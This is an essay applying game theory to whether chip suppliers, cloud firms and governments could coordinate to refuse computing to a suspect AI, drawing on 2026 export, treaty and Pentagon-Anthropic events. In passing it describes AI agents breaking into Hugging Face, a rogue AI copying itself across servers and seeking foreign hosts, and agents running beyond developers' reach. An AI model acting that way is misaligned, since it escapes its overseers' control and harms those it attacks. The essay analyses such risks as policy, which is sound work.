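Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, has faced a more expensive choice over its sales to China. The US government began restricting exports of advanced chips there in 2022. In January 2026, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, the government eased the rules for a powerful chip called the H200 and began considering export applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and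 ByteDance.

Huang had said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This is close to the pessimists' argument that a rival will take any customer a supplier refuses. If Chinese chipmakers could fill the gap, Nvidia would lose sales by holding back, without keeping AI chips from China.

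In November, a week after Huang resigned, Nvidia stopped the shipments anyway. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said it had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised how much national security was changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). New American export rules had come out the day before Kress spoke.

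Nvidia may have given up sales that it couldn't have made, so this shouldn't be treated as a firm sacrificing profit for safety. China had already restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter.

It is also unclear whether a rival has filled the gap. China wants its own industry to fill it, but Chinese companies' need for computing is still growing, and several large internet firms each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before the halt. They would have had less reason to buy them if Chinese chips had met all their needs. A rival that can replace only some of the lost supply would leave a large AI project short of computing. But a suspect AI might need much less, so even an inferior replacement could keep it running.

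Export limits differ from refusing a suspect AI in other ways too. They apply to a whole country's companies, most of which want chips for ordinary business. The American officials who support the limits mainly want to stay ahead of a rival state, whereas suppliers refusing a hostile AI would be trying to avoid a danger to all of them. A Chinese chipmaker that replaces Nvidia has no reason to fear the result, so the game lacks the shared loss that the optimists' case depends on. And a suspect AI would be trying to get more computing, while China's government was keeping some chips out.

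The sales figures are still useful for comparing what different suppliers have at stake. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so its licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent. The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX each year equals about 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Suppose each of these amounts came from a suspect AI instead, that a catastrophe would cost each firm a year's revenue, and that a hostile AI was certain to cause one. Nvidia would want to join a general refusal once *p* passed about 2 percent, but SpaceX would gain by serving alone until *p* reached about 80 percent. Between those two values, a chipmaker willing to refuse would have to expect the cloud firm to keep running the AI on chips it already had.

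## What governments have done

If a chipmaker and a cloud firm are in the same country, their government could order both to refuse service to a suspect AI, and neither would have to trust the other. The US government already decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. But an AI refused service in one country could look for a host abroad, and a foreign government might welcome it as a way to get ahead. Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether governments fear a rogue AI more than they fear each other.

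### What a state has at stake

A state bears far more of the harm than a firm does. In an earlier example, a catastrophe did 100 units of harm to each of two suppliers and 10,000 to everyone else. Suppose the suppliers are in different countries and each country suffers half the total, or 5,100. If a government counted all of its country's harm, and its only gain from letting the AI run was its supplier's profit of 10, it would want to join a general refusal once *p* passed 0.2 percent. But the supplier would gain by serving alone until *p* reached 10 percent.

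A state can also compel its own firms. If two governments controlled all eleven suppliers between them, the game would have two players instead of eleven. When *p* was 20 percent, each firm had to think that each of the others was at least 88 percent likely to refuse. With the same payoffs, each government would need to think that the other was at least 29 percent likely to refuse.

But serving the AI can give a state power over its rivals, which it can't give a cloud firm. Suppose two states would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and a hostile AI is certain to cause one if either state lets it run. If only one state uses the AI, that state gains power worth 12 and its rival loses 12. If both use it, neither gains an advantage.

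| Chance that the AI is hostile | Both refuse | Serve alone | Refuse alone | Both serve | Trust needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 7 | −17 | −5 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 0 | −8 | −32 | −20 | 60% |
| 40% | 0 | −28 | −52 | −40 | 30% |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 12 percent and an assurance game above that. It is never deadlock, because if both states serve the AI, both face the danger and neither gains an advantage over the other. The same is true of RAND's two-country model of the race. But when *p* is 20 percent, each state needs about twice as much confidence that the other will refuse as the suppliers did, since a state that refuses alone faces a stronger rival as well as a dangerous AI.

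### Do governments share the fear?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the simplest version of the optimists' case. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he argued that countries will be forced to coordinate because none of them wants superintelligence to take over. GZERO Media (2025) reported that he made a similar argument in December 2025. He hopes scientists can give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for people, and he thinks this could be one of the few areas of AI where governments' interests align.

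Hinton is probably right that no government wants a takeover, but governments could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players also prefer joint refusal to joint service. A government could fear a takeover and still let a suspect AI run because it thought the danger was small or trusted its own engineers to contain it. It would also lose much less by sharing a method for making AI care about people than by giving up a capable AI that its rival might then use. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, Hinton himself said that competition between countries such as the US and China made the development of AI inevitable, though a takeover would be bad for everyone.

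China's president, Xi Jinping, has publicly expressed some of the fear Hinton expects. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards for AI at the White House on September 24, while President Trump resisted curbs. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

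It's hard to know how much weight to give these statements. A government that thought it was behind in AI would have a reason to ask for limits, whatever it believed about the danger. And a leader who plays down the danger in public may take it more seriously in private.

If the two leaders meant what they said, though, the difference between them would be a problem for the optimists, because an unworried government can stop a worried one from refusing. Suppose Chinese leaders put *p* at 20 percent and American leaders put it at 5 percent. In the table above, the US would then serve the AI whatever China did. China would prefer that both refuse, but if it knew the American estimate it would serve too, because it would lose 32 by refusing alone and 20 by serving.

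### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks planned for November (Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026)). CBS News did not call any of this a major breakthrough, but analysts it cited thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a danger shared by both countries, complicated by their competition.

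An incident channel could help a great deal in an assurance game. If American investigators found that a suspect AI had copied itself to servers in both countries, they could send Beijing the evidence and know that it had arrived. That shared knowledge could be enough for both countries to refuse the AI service, as in the example of the report read aloud to two suppliers. In a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing would only learn from the same message that a valuable AI was looking for a host.

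The channel also works only if governments are willing to use it. A state whose own AI had escaped might keep quiet to avoid revealing how capable the system was, or to avoid giving its rival a reason to attack the data centres running it.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. A state gives up little by promising to keep humans involved if its generals want that anyway. The promise also concerns an AI that still obeys its operators, so a state could keep the promise and still run a system that other countries suspected.

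### What the Paris Call asks of its signers

On November 9, governments and companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks that signers will address together.

The Dutch government's page lists these signers:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
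- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a different count of six states and ten companies. It leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

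Two of the commitments come close to refusing service. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. This covers only operations "within their control", so it wouldn't apply to the Brown University agent, which ran on machines its developer couldn't access. The signers also committed to early warning systems and recognised the value of quickly sharing information about serious "AI control incidents". That would help them respond to the same evidence at the same time.

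None of them promised to withhold anything from a dangerous AI. Most of the companies that signed develop AI, and only Microsoft is among the largest sellers of computing. Amazon and Nvidia didn't sign. The Netherlands has leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but withholding those machines would take even longer to affect a running AI than withholding chips. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

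The Paris Call still gives the optimists some support, because nine governments, along with rival companies, signed a statement expressing fear of losing control of AI. But the two governments whose rivalry most worries the pessimists did not sign, and the signers gave up very little.

### The UN's call for a framework

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a race to the bottom on AI safety and argued that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In the supplier model, refusals won't solve it under those conditions either.

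At the close of a summit in Barbados on November 23, Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He also wanted them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he would start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

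Common testing could bring states' estimates of *p* closer together, but it wouldn't stop a state that accepted the common estimate and still wanted the power. Guterres can't compel anyone, and the US and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

Another proposal from the Barbados summit could make refusal harder. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give more countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. This is a reasonable goal, since most countries have little computing power of their own. But each pool would be another place where a suspect AI could run, and another set of officials would have to agree to switch it off.

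### Restraint through threats

Pessimists can point to how the US government describes its aims. The title of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan begins "Winning the Race". According to DW, Trump said the plan would remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and the Pentagon said in 2026 that the American military was fast becoming an "AI-first fighting force". A government that expects to win a race will be slow to give up one of its best systems on evidence short of proof.

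*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a route to restraint that doesn't depend on trust. It argues that any state trying to dominate the others through AI endangers all of them, because it could lose control of its AI or, if it keeps control, its rivals may be helpless against it. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, through covert cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres.

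Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in it. They expect voluntary pauses by industry to change nothing. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

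In the earlier table, a state that serves the AI alone gains 7 when *p* is 5 percent. Now suppose its rival would attack the data centres, and that the attack has an even chance of switching off the AI and doing damage worth 10. The expected payoff from serving alone is then half of 7 minus half of 10, or −1.5. The state would rather join a general refusal, though it fears the AI no more than before.

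The rival also has a reason to carry out the threat. It would lose 17 by doing nothing, and an attack that works half the time would cut its expected loss to 8.5. So it would attack unless it expected to lose more than 8.5 from retaliation.

These numbers turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but each state still has to be 70 percent sure that the other will refuse. If attacks worked nine times in ten, a state wouldn't need even that trust, because it would lose 1.7 on average by refusing and attacking, compared with 5 if both states served.

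Sabotage is poorly suited to some suspect AIs, however. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses large projects, which need large data centres that spies can find. A finished AI can run on far less hardware, and an attack on one host might only make it move to another. The state that owned the data centres might also mistake an attack on a rogue AI for an attack on itself. That would be easy to do if the two countries' leaders disagreed about *p*, and it could start a war over a system that neither wanted.

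The strategy also has a more cooperative part. Hendrycks and colleagues think that all states have an interest in keeping advanced AI away from terrorists, and that they should track AI chips and stop smugglers, as they did with uranium. No great power gains much by arming terrorists, so states have little to fear from one another when they cooperate on this.

A lot therefore depends on whether governments would treat a suspect AI as a terrorist or as a rival's weapon. If it had escaped from its developer, stolen money and attacked several countries, they might hunt it together. If it was still working for one government and only outsiders suspected it, the others would probably treat it as that government's weapon, even if the evidence against it was just as strong.

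### Washington holds back American models

In the summer of 2026, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to American companies' most advanced models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the first case involved Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the second OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration had publicly championed deregulation because it didn't want to slow these companies in the race against China, but officials admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

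This counts against a simple version of the pessimists' case. The government held back some of America's best AI without any promise that China would do the same and without proof that the models would cause harm, even though it had already been saying that the race was vital.

But Axios attributes both interventions to fears about cybersecurity. If the main worry was that criminals or foreign spies would use the models to break into American networks, delay protected the US whatever China did, which makes this a harmony game. Delay is also a smaller sacrifice than refusal, because the companies kept their models and the government could go on studying or using them while the public waited.

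The interventions were improvised, and some members of Congress wanted the government to have clearer authority to act. On July 23, soon after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a private company to shut down an AI if humans lost control of it, and would require companies to preserve records so investigators could learn what went wrong. As DW notes, the government would still depend on the cooperation of companies that want to make a profit.

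An order like this could solve the problem between two American cloud firms, since neither could take the other's customer. Firms might welcome it. Hinton doubted that AI companies would voluntarily set aside a third of their computing for safety tests, but thought they might not object if all of them had to. Axios found similar views among the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who all proposed a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much of this power the government should hold.

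The order would apply only within the US, though. If the AI had already reached a foreign host, the US would again face the game between states.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government also tried to make a large part of the economy stop dealing with one AI company. The dispute was over terms of use, and nobody involved claimed that the AI was escaping human control. Still, it is the closest a state has come to leading a refusal of service.

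Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally labelled Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

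The government usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states, as Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, points out. Trump and Hegseth also went further than the Pentagon's own systems. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes three measures that ended up in court:

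| Measure | Who had to stop | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | An appeals court upheld it, 2–1, on September 25 |
| Trump's government-wide ban | Federal agencies | A judge in San Francisco blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Military contractors, in all their business | The same judge blocked it in August |

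The third measure, a ban on all business with Anthropic, comes closest to cutting off an AI. The first two stopped the government from buying Claude, but the third, taken literally, would have stopped military contractors, including several of the largest cloud firms, from selling Anthropic computing power.

It's harder to say who obeyed Hegseth's order that contractors avoid Anthropic. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so some customers evidently left or stayed away. But in May, while the case was still in court, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, even though it does a great deal of work for the American military. SpaceX had $15 billion a year at stake, and it may have doubted that the order was lawful or that anyone would enforce it.

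The judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also struck down a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider its ruling, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to hear the case again.

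A government with strong evidence that an AI was dangerous would have a better case than Hegseth had for his order to contractors. The appeals court's reasoning might help such a government even if its evidence fell short of proof. The majority held that the law on supply chain risks doesn't require a bad motive, and that Hegseth could cut off Claude entirely without first examining every use of it. But this law covers only what the government and its contractors use in government work, so it doesn't make a cloud firm turn off a private customer's servers. Allowing 180 days would also be far too long for an AI that may be copying itself.

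An order to refuse service also persuades others only as far as they trust the government that gives it. The US has applied a security label in a contract dispute, so the next time it calls an AI dangerous, a foreign government might suspect a similar motive and lower its estimate of *p*, perhaps by enough to serve the AI.

The Pentagon treated a supplier's ability to refuse as a danger in itself, which may be the most worrying part of the episode for suppliers. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, a Pentagon official wrote that he doubted Anthropic could be relied on not to disable its software. The appeals court took seriously the prospect of AI models shutting down unexpectedly during important operations.

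Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a new hearing. If the military came to rely on an AI that later fell under suspicion, a cloud firm might have to defy its own government to switch it off.

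## Whether promises, penalties or payments can change the game

Governments can also make it easier to refuse a suspect AI by fining suppliers that serve it or paying those that don't. Either would change the payoffs that optimists and pessimists disagree about. Promises are easier to make, and in 2026 leaders of AI companies said repeatedly that they would slow down if their rivals did too.

### How large a fine has to be

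Suppose *p* is 6 percent in the supplier model. The expected loss is 6, so a supplier that serves alone gains 10 − 6 = 4, and the suppliers are in a prisoner's dilemma. A fine *f* for serving alone lowers the sole-server gain from *b1* to *b1* − *f*. Mutual refusal becomes an equilibrium when

*b1* − *f* < *qpL*

so the fine has to be more than 4. At 8 percent, anything above 2 would do, because fear of the AI does more of the work.

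The table shows what a fine or payment of 5 does at 6 percent, depending on who pays or receives it:

| Measure | Both refuse | Serve alone | Refuse alone | Both serve | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | −6 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Fine for serving alone | 0 | −1 | −6 | −2 | Assurance game |
| Fine for serving at all | 0 | −1 | −6 | −7 | Harmony |
| Payment to each if both refuse | 5 | 4 | −6 | −2 | Assurance game |
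| Payment to anyone who refuses | 5 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Harmony |
| Payment only for refusing alone | 0 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Chicken |

If the fine applies only to a supplier that serves alone, each supplier still has to be 80 percent sure that the other will refuse. Raising the fine to 12 lowers this threshold to 33 percent. If the fine applies to every supplier that serves, each does better to refuse whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

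Compensation can have the same effects as a fine, but it has to be paid every time a supplier refuses service, whereas a fine that works doesn't have to be collected. Compensation would also give suppliers a reason to exaggerate the evidence against an AI, or to take on dubious customers hoping to be paid to drop them.

The payment in the last row fails at 6 percent because each supplier would still rather serve if the other refused. It would work much better at 12 percent, where the suppliers are already in an assurance game and each hesitates to refuse only because it might give up 4 for nothing. A guarantee to repay slightly more than 4 to any supplier that refused alone would remove that worry, and nobody would claim the money if both refused.

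A government could also excuse suppliers from their contracts. If avoided damages make up 3 of the 10 that a sole server gains, a law cancelling those damages would lower the gain to 7, and a fine of just over 1 would be enough.

For a real supplier, the fine might have to be billions of dollars. Suppose SpaceX had a year's rent of $15 billion at stake, feared a loss of $175 billion and put *p* at 6 percent. Its expected loss would be $10.5 billion, which is $4.5 billion less than the rent. The fine would have to exceed that difference, or $9 billion if SpaceX thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine. A small data-centre operator couldn't pay a fine close to that size, so it might ignore the threat.

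### Fines and payments across borders

No authority can fine suppliers in every country. A government can punish a foreign cloud firm by barring it from the domestic market or cutting off its supply of chips, but this works only if the firm needs that market or those chips. It would also do little to sway a state that was sheltering the AI for its military value.

Two states could penalize serving the AI alone by each leaving a deposit with a third party. In the earlier example of two rival states, a state that serves the AI alone gains 7 when *p* is 5 percent. If each state deposited 8 and lost it by serving alone, that gain would become a loss of 1, and the game would become an assurance game. If the forfeited deposit went to the state that refused, each state would need to be 80 percent sure that the other would refuse before refusing itself. If nobody received the deposit, each would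 need to be 92 percent sure, because refusing alone would leave a state worse off. But both states would have to trust whoever held the deposits, and a state that expected to gain enough from the AI would serve it anyway and forfeit its deposit.

Other countries would have good reason to pay the two suppliers to refuse service. In the example where a catastrophe costs everyone else 10,000, their expected loss is 600 when *p* is 6 percent, while paying each supplier 5 would cost only 10. But each country would rather let the others pay, so the countries could face a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

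### Retaliation instead of fines

Players who expect to meet again can punish each other without a government. Abraham and colleagues show how by extending their model of the race to AGI to repeated rounds. In each round, the two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. If AGI arrives by the end of the round, the game ends. Otherwise, each country collects an interim return from its AI and they play again.

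If each round were a prisoner's dilemma and both countries knew which round would be the last, restraint would fail. Neither would fear retaliation in the last round, so both would accelerate. Nothing they did in the round before could change that, so they would accelerate then too, and so on back to the first round.

When nobody knows which round will be the last, permanent retaliation against a country that accelerates, a strategy called "grim trigger", can sustain restraint. Let *k* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let the interim return be *C* for each country if both keep to the baseline, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. As before, *A* and *B* are the payoffs for getting AGI first and second, *c* is the shared cost of accelerating, and *x* is the slower country's chance of winning. Restraint lasts if

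*c* + (*k*/(1 − *k*)) × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *k*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *k*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is the value of continued restraint, which avoids the shared danger and preserves the better interim returns. The right side is what a country gains in the round when it breaks away, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives then and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

With *A* at 10, *B* at 2, *x* at 0.25 and *c* at 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries play it once. Now let *C* be 1, *D* be 0.5 and *F* be 1.5:

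| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Value of restraint | Gain from breaking away | Does restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.9 | No |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | On the border |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.1 | Yes |

The threat of retaliation deters cheating less when AGI could arrive very soon, because the round in which a country cheats may be the last. Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of arrival constant but note that it might change as technology advances. If it rose, restraint would be weakest just before AGI arrived. Both countries could foresee that, which would weaken restraint in earlier rounds too.

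Two suppliers would face a similar calculation if they expected a series of suspect AIs. Suppose *p* is 6 percent each time, and each supplier refuses until the other serves, then always serves from the next case on. A supplier that serves first gains 4 once and then loses 2 in every later case, while one that keeps refusing gets 0. Serving first is better for it unless the chance of another case is above 67 percent, or about 71 percent if a catastrophe would end the series.

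After the summer of 2026, suppliers might be that confident of another minor incident. But an AI dangerous enough to require a general refusal might appear only once. If so, suppliers would have to punish each other through their ordinary business. For example, a chipmaker could sell its next batch of chips to someone other than the cloud firm. This would work like a fine if the cloud firm lost more than 4 by going without the chips. But the chipmaker would have to give up a good customer, so the cloud firm might not believe the threat.

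Grim trigger also gives a suspect AI more hosts, because suppliers have to serve it themselves to punish another supplier for serving it.

### What AI companies have promised

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis answered, "I think so." But he said a pause would take international collaboration, and Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* concluded that the two men were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

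Anthropic went further on June 4. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon be able to develop its own successors, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and there were systems to verify that they had. It added that an agreement would have to define what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

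This is a conditional commitment to hold back if others do, though Anthropic named no other companies and said only what it "expected" to do. The same document calls the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous, because a developer that continued while the others paused could inherit the lead. So Anthropic made this commitment while conceding the pessimists' main premise, at least for defection that nobody can see. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities fits this, since a firm that can hide its progress can keep its lead longer.

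Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares days earlier. The timing is a reason for caution, but it doesn't reveal the motive, because investors might like a company that seemed responsible or worry about one that wanted to slow its own growth.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control, so society might need a way to buy time. But competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet had the means to slow everyone together. The signers asked the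 US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By August 4 there were more than 1,300, according to Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

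The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted a count that compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

SpaceX was missing, which could matter for refusal too because it also rents out computing power. But in September, Elon Musk said he agreed with Amodei's call for AI firms to slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

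Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future" and hoped to help a US-led effort to make that possible. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Some critics thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI compared its opening to engineers announcing that a bridge could improve commutes when they disagreed only about how likely it was to collapse. He wanted it to say that society might need to stop before automated research got out of control. thezvi also preferred stronger wording, but thought many fewer people would have signed it.

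Other critics, according to The AI Daily Brief, complained that the signers were virtue signalling, were naive about China, and wanted the government to stop work that their own companies could stop. Some also saw an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established firms get rules that protect them from competitors.

Like the Paris Call, the statement doesn't ask anyone to refuse service to a suspect AI. It also doesn't ask the companies to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

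Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust problems. Cloud firms that agreed to cut off a customer might face the same problem, because competition law can treat a joint refusal to deal as an illegal boycott. A legal exemption for firms that refuse to serve suspect AIs would remove one legal risk of refusing.

### How much a conditional promise proves

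A company in an assurance game would promise to slow down if others did, and mean it. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to make the same promise, because it does best when its rivals slow down and it doesn't. Suppose we start out thinking the two games are equally likely, and that 95 percent of companies in an assurance game would make the promise, compared with 80 percent of those in a prisoner's dilemma. Hearing the promise should then raise our estimate of the probability that the company is in an assurance game only from 50 to 54 percent.

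Even in an assurance game, a company might break a promise to refuse service. In the supplier model with *p* at 12 percent, a supplier that has already decided to serve loses 2 if the other refuses and 8 if the other serves too. It therefore wants the other to refuse, whatever its own plans, and would make any promise that helped bring that about.

If it takes effect only after every major developer in several countries has stopped, a company that thinks this very unlikely also gives up almost nothing by making the promise.

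In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments, nearly all the students kept their pledges when they played a clear assurance game, but most broke them when uncertainty about the threshold turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Actions that set a company back are better evidence. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused some training after its own models' attacks. Neither company waited for all its rivals to stop. This counts against the idea that competition makes any delay impossible, but both companies also needed to fix their own security, and a short pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

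In his September plan, Amodei asked leading AI companies to give outside evaluators offices, laptops and lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). A company planning to cheat would have more reason to avoid admitting such evaluators than to avoid making a promise. If 60 percent of companies in an assurance game would admit them, but only 15 percent of those in a prisoner's dilemma would, then a company's admitting them would raise our estimate of the chance that it is in an assurance game from 50 to 80 percent. The actual strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluators can see and publish.

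A company's lobbying also affects how believable its promises are. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company might oppose a particular bill because it was badly written, but resisting audits is hard to reconcile with a promise that depends on companies being able to check one another.

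### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the July events as a classic prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but any company or country that slowed down alone risked defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company would keep racing after all its rivals had stopped, and neither Axios nor Transformer provides evidence on that.

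Axios also noted that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI. If investors would lose heavily even from a slowdown that every company joined, the game may be a deadlock, in which the companies prefer racing together to stopping together.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument against a pause is just as ambiguous. In September he said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A player in an assurance game who expected the other to defect would say the same. But Bessent added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. If he thinks getting ahead of China matters as much as not falling behind, the US might keep going even if China stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

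### What verification can and cannot do

Verification solves the problem in an assurance game. At 12 percent, a supplier needs to be at least 67 percent sure that the other supplier will refuse before it refuses too. Suppose it is only 50 percent sure, and then an inspector who is right nine times out of ten reports that the other supplier has closed the AI's account. It can now be 90 percent sure, so it refuses.

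At 6 percent, the same report doesn't help, because a supplier that knows the other has refused still gains 4 by serving. It has also learned that it is the AI's only host, so it can raise its price.

Verification can still help in a prisoner's dilemma by making penalties work. If inspectors catch every supplier that serves alone, a fine of just over 4 is enough at 6 percent. If they catch only a quarter, the fine has to exceed 16. Abraham and colleagues point out that retaliation also depends on detection, because a country can't punish cheating it doesn't know about.

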